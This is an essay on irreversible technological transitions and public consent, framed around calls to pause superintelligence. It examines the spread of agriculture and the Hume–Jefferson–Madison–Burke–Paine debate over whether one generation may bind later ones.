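# Irreversible technological transitions that no public consented to, and what they imply for superintelligence

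## What an irreversible transition is and what consenting to one would mean

An irreversible technological transition is a society-wide change that later people cannot undo, or can undo only with losses they will not accept. Farming, industrial manufacture, dependence on fossil fuels, the internet, and the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons all fit this definition, some better than others. Each bound generations who had no part in starting it, and the people it would bind never approved it beforehand.

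This history now figures in a dispute about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). If no public approved farming, factories or the internet in advance, is it reasonable to require approval for superintelligence? The answer depends partly on what happened in the earlier cases and partly on what "irreversible" and "consent" mean, since people use both words loosely.

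### Strict and practical irreversibility

In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific articles that rely on the idea of irreversibility and found that about three quarters never define it. The articles used "irreversible" both for changes that are final, such as extinction, and for changes that might reverse over thousands of years but not on a human timescale.

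In politics, the cost of reversing a transition matters as much as the time it takes. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German study of democratic theory, separates strict irreversibility, where the earlier options no longer exist even in principle, from practical irreversibility, where a society could go back but only at a prohibitive cost. His preferred example of the strict kind is radioactive waste, which a country must store safely for ten thousand years even if it shuts down all its reactors now. He has doubts about the textbook example, an extinct species, because biologists often struggle to prove that a species has gone, and someone may one day revive it.

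Farming is irreversible in practice, though no law of nature stops people from foraging again. A population that has grown to a size only farming can feed could not return to foraging without mass starvation. Transitions become irreversible in this way through lock-in, in which population, infrastructure, skills or interests come to depend on a technology and leaving it becomes harder. According to Andrae, enough past choices in favour of one option can make it better than every alternative, including those that might have been more efficient at the start.

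He counts a cost as prohibitive only if a whole society shrinks from it although it would prefer the alternative. Dismantling the Palast der Republik in Berlin cost more than €100 million, but that was not prohibitive, because the work went ahead. The test separates people who keep a technology because they like it from people who keep it because giving it up would hurt too much, even though the two groups can look identical from the outside.

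A transition can be irreversible even if a parliament can repeal the law that allowed it. For example, a parliament can withdraw a nuclear plant's licence, but the waste the plant has already produced will remain.

Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, argues that on a sensible conception, a change is irreversible if people cannot get back to a relevantly similar state of affairs. Repainting a wall can therefore reverse a change to its color, even though the earlier moment is gone. This answers the objection that everything is irreversible, which would leave the word unable to distinguish one change from another. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, grants that any loss is irreversible in a sense because time flows. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes losses as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever can be done is not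 enough.

That keeps the concept usable but doesn't show which irreversible losses deserve concern. *Irreversible Losses*, an earlier talk by Spiekermann (2019), compares the Great Barrier Reef with a local pond that somebody fills in. The pond's loss may be just as permanent as the reef's would be, but few people mind. So the concern must rest on some view of what later generations will value, and nobody knows what ideas of a good life they will choose to live by. Spiekermann treats this ignorance as a reason for caution, since an irreversible loss closes off options that may matter more to later people than to us. Economists use the term "option value" for the worth of keeping a choice open while information comes in. His later chapter gives two further reasons: people care about some goods surviving beyond their own lifetimes, and they may have duties to those who come after, though he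 concedes that such duties are hard to spell out.

These are reasons for avoiding *some* irreversible losses, and a transition usually creates options as well as destroying them. Doorn (2025), in *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, draws on the political philosopher Brian Barry to argue that irreversible consequences are less worrying when they open new opportunities, or when someone can compensate later people for them, than when they simply leave those people with fewer possibilities. But someone has to weigh the options gained against those lost, and the demand for consent is about who should do so.

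### Kinds of consent

Prior consent is agreement from the affected people before anyone makes the change. Its most demanding form is informed consent. Before an operation, for example, a surgeon explains the procedure, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient understands, is free to refuse, and signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives one non-expert a veto over some interventions, even against many expert physicians. The patient can also withdraw consent. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable because it exists partly to protect bodily integrity, though she doubts that the same rules govern consent to the use of property.

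Neither the veto nor the right to withdraw carries over easily to a whole society. If every affected person held a veto, one refusal among millions would stop any technology. New traffic rules can change accident rates on a large scale, yet hardly anyone thinks they need each citizen's agreement. The right to withdraw fails for a different reason, which is that a society can't withdraw from a transition after the point of no return.

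A public may be able to give informed consent to a technology like farming or the internet without knowing where it will lead. Volunteers in early drug trials do not know all the side effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not generally count against their consent when their ignorance comes only from the early stage of the science. Some choices also change a person's values so deeply that she cannot grasp the choice beforehand. On one argument, her consent still holds if she knows how little she understands and prefers to go ahead. A public could perhaps consent in the same way, provided somebody told it honestly how much was unknown.

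Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave an office example, which *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarises. A chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, asks "Any objections?", and hears none. The silence counts, but only under conditions:

- The members know that their consent is at issue.
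- They have a definite and reasonable time in which to object, and know how to do so.
- They know when that time ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not cost them dearly.

John Locke thought that merely being in a country's territory expressed consent to its government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) judges that he stretched the idea of consent too far, and David Hume compared such a resident to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. Simmons's conditions count just as strongly against the idea that people consent to a technology by using it. Someone born in a farming village who buys bread has not agreed to agriculture by doing so, because nobody set a period for objections and objecting meant going hungry.

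Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were well informed and someone asked them. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious stranger after a car crash, because most people would want the operation and nothing suggests that this patient is different. The standard complaint, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put it, is that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Enoch takes the complaint seriously but does not conclude that hypothetical consent never matters. To work out when it does, he considers how deep a person's relevant commitments are and how central they are to who she is. That helps with the crash victim, who can safely be assumed to want to live. It helps less with a transition lasting centuries, because the answer depends so much on whom one imagines asking. A forager who had heard about anaesthetics might answer differently from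 one who had heard about famine and rent.

Democratic authorization, unlike all of these, comes from a procedure that gives everyone bound by a decision an equal say, directly or through representatives. If a town council lowers the speed limit, drivers who opposed the change must slow down too. No individual has a veto, and voters don't have to understand much. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Medical vs Democratic Consent* (2011) says voters need not even know who the other candidate is, although their votes authorize the use of sometimes deadly force. People who demand democratic approval for a technology are therefore asking for much less than a surgeon needs from a patient.

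Majority rule has a weakness when the decision is irreversible. A defeated minority has reason to accept majority rule because it may win next time and change the law. Andrae quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and observes that this is meaningful only if later majorities can reverse a decision's consequences as well as the decision itself. People not yet born will also live under the result without having voted on it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a paper on how members of the public could report problems with AI systems already in use, describes the consent of the governed as a continuing process that includes the power to revoke it.

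Retrospective endorsement is approval from people who already live with the result. For example, a girl who cried when her parents made her take swimming lessons might thank them at twenty. Whether such thanks can justify what came before is disputed. Chwang (2009) reports that most philosophers reject the idea of consent after the fact, then tries to defend it by arguing that the usual objections apply either to both prior and later consent or to neither. If prior consent can make an act permissible, he reasons, so can later consent. Sun doubts that later consent can do so.

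A society-wide change also helps to form the people who judge it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, imagines a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything in her upbringing taught her that only productive lives have value. Her consent seems less than fully effective. She consents before the surgery, but the same doubt applies to later approval from people who grew up after a transition and were shaped by it. Doorn gives an example in which such people might not notice what they had lost. In 2020, Groeskamp and Kjellsson proposed closing off the North Sea with two enormous dams. If the dams ended the main bird migrations over northwestern Europe, people born later might never miss the birds, having never known the joy of them. That would not make the loss acceptable. It also doesn't follow that these people's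 approval counts for nothing, since everyone's values are shaped by their circumstances.

### Four things "nobody consented" can mean

The sentence "nobody consented to it" sounds like a single complaint. It covers at least four situations, and they call for different responses.

A lack of public consent can mean that nobody asked the public. A government or company could have given other people a say in its decision but did not, perhaps because the work was secret. In that case, the decision-makers are to blame.

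A public may not have consented because nobody could have asked it. Some changes build up from many small steps over generations, so there is never a single proposal to accept or reject. People not yet born can never be asked. Reformers have suggested parliamentary seats for representatives of future generations, or independent offices to speak for them, but Doorn notes that such bodies still start from present-day values.

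"Nobody consented" can also mean that some people publicly refused and others overruled them. The phrase is rather misleading then, because it leaves out the refusal. One would want to know how the objectors were overruled and whether they had a vote.

It can also mean that people agreed individually but never together. Each household in a town starts driving to the new supermarket on the ring road for its own good reasons, and five years later the shops in the centre have closed. Every purchase was voluntary, but the residents never decided together to lose their high street, and a household that wants the old shops back cannot get them by changing where it shops.

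A single transition can involve several of these, for different groups or at different times. A technology may begin with a decision made without consulting the public, then spread as people freely choose to buy it.

### Two conclusions from the same history

One view is that prior consent is an impossible standard, because the unborn cannot agree to anything and the living will not all agree. None of the great transitions met this standard, and many people alive today are glad that at least some of them happened. On this view, requiring consent for superintelligence would apply a rule that nobody applied to the plough or the steam engine, and that would have forbidden most major transitions.

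The opposite conclusion is that the past shows what goes wrong without consent, and that earlier generations' failure to ask gives nobody permission to do the same. Palombella (2023), in *Irreversible Choices and Future Generations' Rights*, provides a philosophical basis for this position. Someone who sets a bomb to explode in thirty years is no less responsible for the children it will hit just because they are not yet born. Palombella holds that protecting later people's most essential interests is a matter of justice, not generosity, and regards imposing our own irreversible choices on them as paternalism, if not worse.

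Each conclusion depends on claims that only the cases can test. The argument from impossibility is strongest where nobody could have asked the public, and much weaker where a few people decided in private or overruled those who objected. The argument from past harm must show, besides the harm, that asking would have led to a different and better decision, since the public might have chosen the same thing.

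## Agriculture, about 10,000 to 2000 BC, a change nobody decided on

Farming is the strongest case for the view that prior consent is an impossible standard. According to *Spread of the cycles* (2024), a paper on feedback in human history, it began independently in at least six to ten parts of the world during roughly the last 12,000 years. Many other societies later adopted it. As far as anyone can tell, nobody in any of these places decided to replace one way of life with another. The change took far longer than a lifetime, and the people living through it could not have known where it would lead.

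### Thousands of years without a moment of choice

People ate wild cereals long before they farmed them. Archaeologists have found wheat, barley and oats in significant numbers at Ohalo II, a 23,000-year-old site by the Sea of Galilee. At Jeftelik in western Syria, people harvested wild cereals about 14,000 years ago. They sometimes cut the stems with sickles, but *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* suggests that they often plucked the ears, uprooted the plants or beat the seed into containers. Cereals were one part of a broad and flexible plant diet.

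Domestication changed the plants without anyone having to intend it. The ear of a wild cereal shatters when ripe and scatters its seed. In a few mutant plants the ear stays whole, which is a handicap in the wild but means that harvesters gather more of their grain. If they sow some of that grain, the next crop will contain more of the mutants. After enough harvests and sowings, the crop can hardly spread without people.

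Plant remains show that rice took almost 5,000 years to complete this change, according to *New evidence for rice harvesting in the early Neolithic Lower Yangtze River*. Simulations suggest that sickle harvesting could have completed it within two centuries, but early growers may not have saved late-ripening grain for seed, sown fresh plots every year, or kept their crop well away from wild stands. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* reports that wheat and barley in southwest Asia took 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BC.

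Not everyone accepts this slow timetable. *When half is more than the whole* (2022) warns against a simple reading of some of the main evidence for it, the changing proportions of wild and domestic ears. But even if the change took two centuries rather than 3,000 years, it spanned eight generations rather than about 120, so no generation saw both its beginning and its end.

### Less food for an hour's work

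The first farmers appear to have got less food for an hour of work than foragers did, which is evidence against the idea that people drifted into farming because it was an easier living. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) estimated the hourly food energy from each way of life, using archaeological evidence and data on recent foragers and on farmers who had hand tools and fairly plentiful land. He counted the time spent husking and grinding, and allowed for grain that farmers lost in storage or kept for seed. By his estimates, cereal growing yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour and wild food 1,662, so farmers got about 63% as much. Allowing for the long wait before a harvest and the risk of depending on few crops lowers the figure to 58 or 59%.

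The sample is small and the foragers' returns varied widely, but most of the known biases favor farming. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that people had been improving for millennia. For example, 76% of a harvest of modern einkorn, a kind of wheat, is edible, compared with 46% for wild einkorn. Recent foragers tend to live on poor land because farming societies long ago took over many of the rich coasts and river valleys. The first farmers may therefore have been at an even greater disadvantage than Bowles's figures suggest.

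Bowles argues that people could gain from a little farming even if an average hour of foraging yielded more than an hour of farming. A forager who planted a small plot gave up only her least rewarding foraging, perhaps a long walk for a few poor roots, so the plot only had to yield more than that. But the more people farmed, the better the foraging they had to give up, so this doesn't explain why they came to depend on farming. Bowles looks to population growth and military strength to explain that.

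*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports that traditional farmers use more energy each day than foragers do, and suggests that the first farmers may have accepted extra work in return for a more predictable food supply. Bowles's estimates count against this explanation. He calculated that, for a farmer with two crops, risk is equivalent to losing 8% of her output, compared with 2% for a forager who eats nine wild species. Pests, rot and theft reduce the benefit of storing grain.

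### How a population outgrows foraging

Farming's lock-in came largely through population growth, which works like a ratchet, since each step makes the next one easier.

The first step is settling down. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, a 1987 magazine essay, the scientist Jared Diamond writes that mobile foragers space their children about four years apart because a mother who often moves camp has to carry her toddler, whereas a farming woman can have a child every two years. Some living populations fit this account. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who forage, fish and grow a little food, settled mothers had 7.7 children on average and mobile mothers had 6.6. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* (Page, Ringen and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence across cultures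 that the way women get food predicts how many children they have, but the relationship did not hold in every population.

A population that grows by 0.1% a year doubles in about 693 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.001). Nobody would notice growth this slow, since a village of 200 people would gain about five in a 25-year generation. Estimates of the world's population before farming range from 5 to 10 million, according to *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*. Suppose the population started at 5 million and foraging could feed at most 10 million.

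| Years of growth at 0.1% | Population | Share that foraging could feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 million | everyone |
| 693 | 10 million | everyone, just |
| 1,387 | 20 million | a half |
| 2,080 | 40 million | a quarter |
| 2,774 | 80 million | an eighth |

After two doublings, a general return to foraging would leave half the population without food. If foraging could feed 20 million, each stage would come only one doubling later. Diamond puts the population density of farmers at about a hundred times that of foragers. At 0.1% a year, a population would take about 4,600 years to grow a hundredfold, roughly as long as rice took to become a domestic crop.

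Researchers dispute how fast early farming populations grew. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a widely used theory in which they grew by 1 to 2% a year until disease and poor diet raised death rates to match birth rates. At 1%, a population doubles in 70 years. But *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates long-term growth at only 0.04% a year, at which a population doubles in about 1,730 years, and finds the same rate in societies adopting farming as in foraging societies of the time.

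If that is right, settling down did little to speed up growth over the long run, and farming mattered because it let growth continue after wild food would have run short. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) reply that archaeological evidence is too coarse to show actual growth rates, so an average of 0.04% could hide centuries of rapid growth followed by collapses. The ratchet works at any of these rates, but much faster at some than at others.

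The third step is the loss of land and skills. Farmers burn and clear the places where people used to hunt and gather. People also lose their knowledge of wild food, since children who grow up on farmed grain have little reason to learn it. The Kalahari foragers Diamond describes eat about 75 kinds of wild plant, and each generation has to learn from the previous one where to find them and when they are ripe.

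Stored food also tied people to farming, since it was worth guarding. KUNC's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) reports that people in what is now Jordan were building stores for extra grain some 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, very early in the process. Bowles suggests that farmers may have invested more in weapons because looters could take their grain and livestock, and that they could then use those weapons, and their greater numbers, to push into their neighbours' land.

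Stored food can also support people who do not farm. In Greek tombs at Mycenae from about 1500 BC, royal skeletons are two or three inches taller than those of commoners and have better teeth. By then states had existed in Mesopotamia and Egypt for well over a thousand years. These states depended largely on grain, so their rulers had a strong reason to keep farmers farming.

### What the skeletons show

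In the 1980s the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from before and after the arrival of farming. One of the sites, made famous by Diamond's essay, was Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists had excavated about 800 skeletons. The community there turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more of the tooth-enamel defects that indicate malnutrition, four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Armelagos estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

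Such figures are hard to interpret. If women have more babies, more of the dead will be infants, and the average age in a cemetery will fall even if each child's chances stay the same. Illness also takes time to mark bone, so a skeleton with lesions belonged to someone who survived the illness for a while. Still, *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews the later work and reports that it has largely confirmed a decline in height and an increase in bone disease, though height occasionally held steady or rose a little.

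Height is hard to interpret because incoming farmers might have been shorter for genetic reasons. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues addressed this in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022) by studying 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both bones and DNA. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and compared it with the height predicted from the person's DNA. Relative to the people before them, farmers of the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than predicted (P = 0.040). After the researchers also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm (P = 0.12). If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

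Only 23 of the 167 people studied lived before farming, and the genetic scores explained just 8% of the variation in height. The study is therefore some evidence that farming modestly harmed health, but it does not establish it. Its estimate is much smaller than the drop in Diamond's example from Greece and Turkey, where men's average height fell by six inches (about 15 cm).

The physical harm also faded, though slowly. Relative to the height predicted from their genes, people of the Iron Age were 3.27 cm taller than Neolithic farmers. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Farming may not have caused all of the decline. A study of the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological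 data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), found important changes among the first farmers, but they were part of trends that lasted for thousands of years before and after farming arrived.

### Was it a mistake?

Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in human history" and blamed it for inequality, disease and despotism. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people* (2016) objects that he never defines "mistake" or says what a successful species would look like. Its title also implies that seven billion people would not exist without farming. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* doubts that foragers suffered less murder, rape and enslavement than farmers did.

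The seven billion people whom farming supports are a good reason not to wish it away now. They are weaker evidence that it was worth it for the first farmers, who bore much of the harm and saw few of the later benefits. Approving of farming today is an extreme form of retrospective endorsement, because nearly everyone able to approve of it would not exist without it.

The word "mistake" implies that somebody could have chosen better, and Diamond's own account gives further reason to doubt that. He writes that growing bands of foragers had to either produce more food or limit their numbers, and that those that turned to farming were "unable to anticipate the evils of farming". If domestication took millennia, few bands can have faced such a clear choice.

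Farming bands outbred the bands that kept foraging, then drove them off or killed them, since "a hundred malnourished farmers can still outfight one healthy hunter". This account is a reconstruction, but if it is roughly right, a band could refuse farming and still lose its way of life because its neighbours had accepted it. To prevent that, foragers across a whole region would have had to refuse together for centuries.

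### Communities that gave up their crops

If population size keeps people farming, they should be able to stop while their numbers are low. *Spread of the cycles* describes a population density above which a little farming becomes worthwhile. When people are few, foraging gives a better return. As they become more crowded, each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while farmers with spare land keep getting about the same return. Once density passes the threshold, people take up some farming, and they can give it up if density drops again.

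Britain may have largely given up growing cereals after adopting them in about 4000 BC. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, Stevens and Fuller (2012) use more than 700 radiocarbon dates from crop remains and edible wild plants across the British Isles to argue that Britons lived largely by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC. They argue that crops were widely grown again only in the Middle Bronze Age. In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop examines plant remains from Scotland to see whether the claim holds everywhere, and proposes other explanations for the pattern. Cereals may therefore have declined in some regions but not in others.

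Even if Stevens and Fuller are right about the whole of Britain, the Britons who gave up cereals kept their animals, so they were still farmers. The population also shrank over the same period, which Stevens and Fuller link to the climate. Fewer people needed less grain, so one would expect a retreat from cereal farming to be possible under these conditions. Some communities in Japan came closer to a real return, going back to hunting and gathering for a time in the first millennium BC, while rice farming was spreading through the islands.

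These cases are evidence that the first planted field did not commit humanity to farming. For centuries or longer, particular communities could stop farming, but they could not stop it from spreading elsewhere, and they lost the option to stop as populations grew. The world now has roughly a thousand times as many people as it did before farming.

### Foragers whom farmers replaced

People drifted slowly into farming in the places where it began, but in most of Europe it arrived with migrants. Foragers in Anatolia, now part of Turkey, had taken up farming, and their descendants carried it across the continent at about a kilometre a year. About 80% of Neolithic Europeans' genetic ancestry came from these farmers and 20% from local foragers, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026).

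Foragers could in principle have learned farming from the newcomers. To find out how many did, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) simulated the spread of farming in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*. They looked for settings that matched both its known speed and the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. In the best match, farmers and foragers rarely mated with each other, and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in any year. The researchers warn that ancestry alone is a poor guide to behaviour, because an expansion driven mainly by migration does not always replace the local ancestry.

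Relations between farmers and foragers may have changed over time. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* (Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues, 2025) used DNA from 67 prehistoric people to model the farmers' route into central Europe, and found that mixing increased locally after the first expansion. The foragers' share of ancestry rose as farming communities absorbed the remaining forager groups.

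Foragers lasted longer in some places than in others. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species. In the model, each population grows towards the number its land can support and loses people in proportion to how often the two populations meet. Fitted to radiocarbon dates, the model gives an average of about 341 years for foragers to disappear from eastern Iberia, 523 for the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 for Denmark. In more than half of the accepted Danish simulations, foragers were still there when the study period ended.

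The samples were small, between 58 and 102 dates per region, and the researchers fitted only scenarios in which the farmers survive in the long run. The model also doesn't show how the foragers disappeared, because its "mortality" covers killing, disease, the loss of hunting grounds and moving away.

These foragers, in Iberia or Denmark, could watch their neighbours farm for generations and could have formed an opinion about it. Nobody could have asked the people who had drifted into farming in Anatolia for theirs, because that way of life did not yet exist. Some of the foragers joined the farmers. Archaeologists have found evidence that others retreated inland or into the mountains, and that some encounters were violent.

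## 1748 to 1826, when thinkers asked whether the living may bind the unborn

The people who drifted into farming left no record of whether they thought they had a right to bind their descendants. By the time Britain began to industrialize, philosophers and politicians were arguing about that right as it applied to governments, debts and land rather than machines.

### Hume's sleeping passenger

Many eighteenth-century writers held that a government has authority only because its people, or their ancestors, agreed to it. David Hume attacked both versions in his essay *Of the Original Contract*, first published in 1748. He argued that an ancient agreement could bind the living only if fathers could bind their children "even to the most remote generations", which supporters of the theory would never accept. There is also no historical record of such agreements. Hume thought almost every known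 government had begun in conquest or usurpation.

Even in the Revolution of 1688, which gave England a new king, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million went along willingly. But they had no say in the decision, and the new government punished those who refused to submit.

Hume argued that staying in a country can express consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning. The best example of tacit consent Hume could find was a foreigner who knows a country's laws before settling there.

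He also argued that people's conduct is poor evidence of their consent. A usurper might drive out a king and rule for ten years without any sign of revolt, before the king returns to cheering crowds. The people lived quietly under both men, although they hated one and welcomed the other, so their obedience doesn't show what they agreed to. People's continued use of a technology is equally weak evidence that they agreed to it.

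Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but a very rare one. He argued that governments usually have authority without it, because society could not survive unless people obeyed. People ought to keep promises for the same reason, so imagining that they promised to obey does not help explain why they should.

Hume's passenger has a good reason to stay aboard, because he would drown if he left, but that doesn't excuse whoever carried him onto the ship. The same reasoning applies to technology. People born into a farming society have a good reason to keep farming, since most of them would otherwise starve, but this doesn't justify making them dependent on farming in the first place.

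Later editions of Hume's essay raise a difficulty for anyone who wants each generation to choose its own government. Each could do so if one generation left all at once and the next then arrived, as with silkworms or butterflies. But people die and are born every hour, so Hume thought newcomers must largely accept the constitution they find.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson tried to avoid this difficulty with arithmetic. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he sent his friend from Paris on 6 September 1789, as the French were drafting a constitution, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another and answered no. He believed the question was new, but the historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, considers much of the letter commonplace for its time.

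Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without destroying it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but not fell the trees.

Jefferson first imagined generations that replace one another all at once, like Hume's butterflies. The members of each are born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they may take on a debt lasting 34 years, at 22 one lasting 33, and at 54 one lasting a single year, because any longer debt would fall on people who had no part in it.

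Real generations overlap, so Jefferson calculated how long it takes for most of the adults alive at the time of a decision to die. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society where that many people are born every year and die at those ages. It would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. This is much shorter than 34 years because those adults include the middle-aged and the old.

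Longer lives would lengthen it. If a country's adults were spread evenly between the ages of 21 and 81, and all died at 81, half would be dead within 30 years.

Jefferson concluded that no debt, law or constitution is valid for more than 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing money from Genoa to eat, drink and be merry. France pays nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝% of the original loan every year for ever. (At 5% compound interest, the debt grows to about 2.53 times the loan in 19 years, so 5% interest on it is about 12⅝% of the loan.) When the first payment falls due, most of the adults who enjoyed the money are dead. Jefferson thought their successors would owe nothing.

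Jefferson argued that an expiry date on laws protects later generations better than the power to repeal laws they dislike. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct repeal, so a law may survive even though most people oppose it.

Putting an expiry date on a law would do little about the technology it allowed, because people may still depend on that technology after the law expires. Jefferson mentioned inventions in the letter only to suggest that inventors should have exclusive rights for 19 years instead of 14. He did not discuss whether the public should have a say in the inventions themselves.

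Jefferson's idea of usufruct is more useful here because it limits what the living may do as well as what the dead may demand. If each generation should be free of the last, it must also leave the next one free. He was still defending the principle in 1824, two years before he died.

### Madison's reply

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea a great one but disputed most of it. He argued that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The living have also inherited what earlier people built, and "the improvements made by the dead form a charge against the living" who benefit from them.

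Some debts mainly benefit people born later. A country that borrows to repel an invader may spare many generations from foreign rule, and Madison thought the existing debt of the United States might be of this kind. Nineteen years could be too short to repay it. He judged such debts by whether the burdens passed on to the living exceeded the benefits.

He also thought expiry dates would be dangerous. If every law lapsed after 19 years, most property rights would lapse too unless the legislature renewed them in time. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over who should own what.

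Madison then turned to majority rule, on which Jefferson's calculation depended. He argued that a majority has no natural right to bind a minority. It can do so only if people have agreed to majority rule, and in strict theory that agreement must be unanimous. But people who come of age later took no part in it. So either everyone must adopt every law again whenever new members join, or each newcomer must expressly accept majority rule, or society must take silence as assent. Madison thought only the last was workable, and doubted that civil society could exist without it.

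This shows that a society may need to presume assent, not that people have given it. Hume would have called the presumption a fiction and relied on the need alone.

Madison presumed that silence meant consent to established constitutions and laws, but for commitments that a legislature cannot revoke at will, he relied mainly on the balance of benefits and burdens. An irreversible technology is more like one of these commitments than like an ordinary law, so weighing its benefits and burdens suits it better than presuming consent from silence.

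### Burke and Paine

The French Revolution made the argument public. Edmund Burke, a member of the British parliament who opposed the revolution, described society in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He compared the living to tenants for life, who have no right to lay waste to the inheritance. Burke wanted to preserve inherited institutions. Jefferson, who wanted to be able to sweep them away, also compared the living to people with temporary use of a property.

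Thomas Paine, who supported the revolution, answered Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791). He argued that every generation is as free to act for itself as those before it, and that trying to govern from beyond the grave is tyranny. In his view, old laws remain in force only because the living could repeal them but don't, and this passes for consent. This argument depends on repeal being possible, so it doesn't cover a technology that people keep because abandoning it would ruin them.

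### When a technology leaves both benefits and burdens

Suppose a generation borrows to build a canal, and leaves its successors a canal worth 100 and a debt of 60. The successors are 40 better off, so by Madison's test it is fair to ask them to pay the debt. If the canal also destroyed a marsh full of fish, they gain overall only if the marsh was worth less than 40. The lender and the borrowers agreed on the size of the debt, but nobody agreed on a price for the marsh, and many of the people who will miss it are not yet born.

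The gains and losses may also fall on different people. The canal owners' descendants collect the tolls, while the fishermen's descendants have lost the fish and receive no tolls. Madison's charge applies to those who take the benefit, so the fishermen's descendants would owe little or nothing and might reasonably ask for compensation.

Paine made a similar claim about farming in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He wrote that cultivation had greatly increased what the earth could yield, but that the private ownership of land that came with it had deprived many people of their natural inheritance. They could not go back to hunting, because hunters need ten times as much land as farmers do. He therefore proposed a national fund to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21.

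Paine held that landowners own the value that cultivation adds but owe the community a rent for the land itself. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* finds much the same analysis in Madison's letter. Both men separated the earth from its improvements, but Madison used the distinction to argue that people who inherit improvements may owe something for them, while Paine used it to argue that landowners owe something to people left without land.

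Benefits that outweigh the burdens would not be enough to justify a transition. Madison wanted to stop the living from imposing "unjust or unnecessary burdens" on their successors. If builders destroy a marsh to dig a canal that they could have routed around it for a little more money, the loss is unnecessary even if later people benefit overall.

A surplus also doesn't show that anyone agreed. A man who comes home to a kitchen his neighbour has rebuilt may owe something for the improvement, but he had no say in it and may have preferred the old one. Madison's argument supports asking later people to help pay for what they inherit, but it doesn't show that they chose it.

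### Whether future people can authorize anything

In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) calls people who do not yet exist "ontologically disenfranchised" because they cannot vote. Philosophers still disagree about what this means for democracy.

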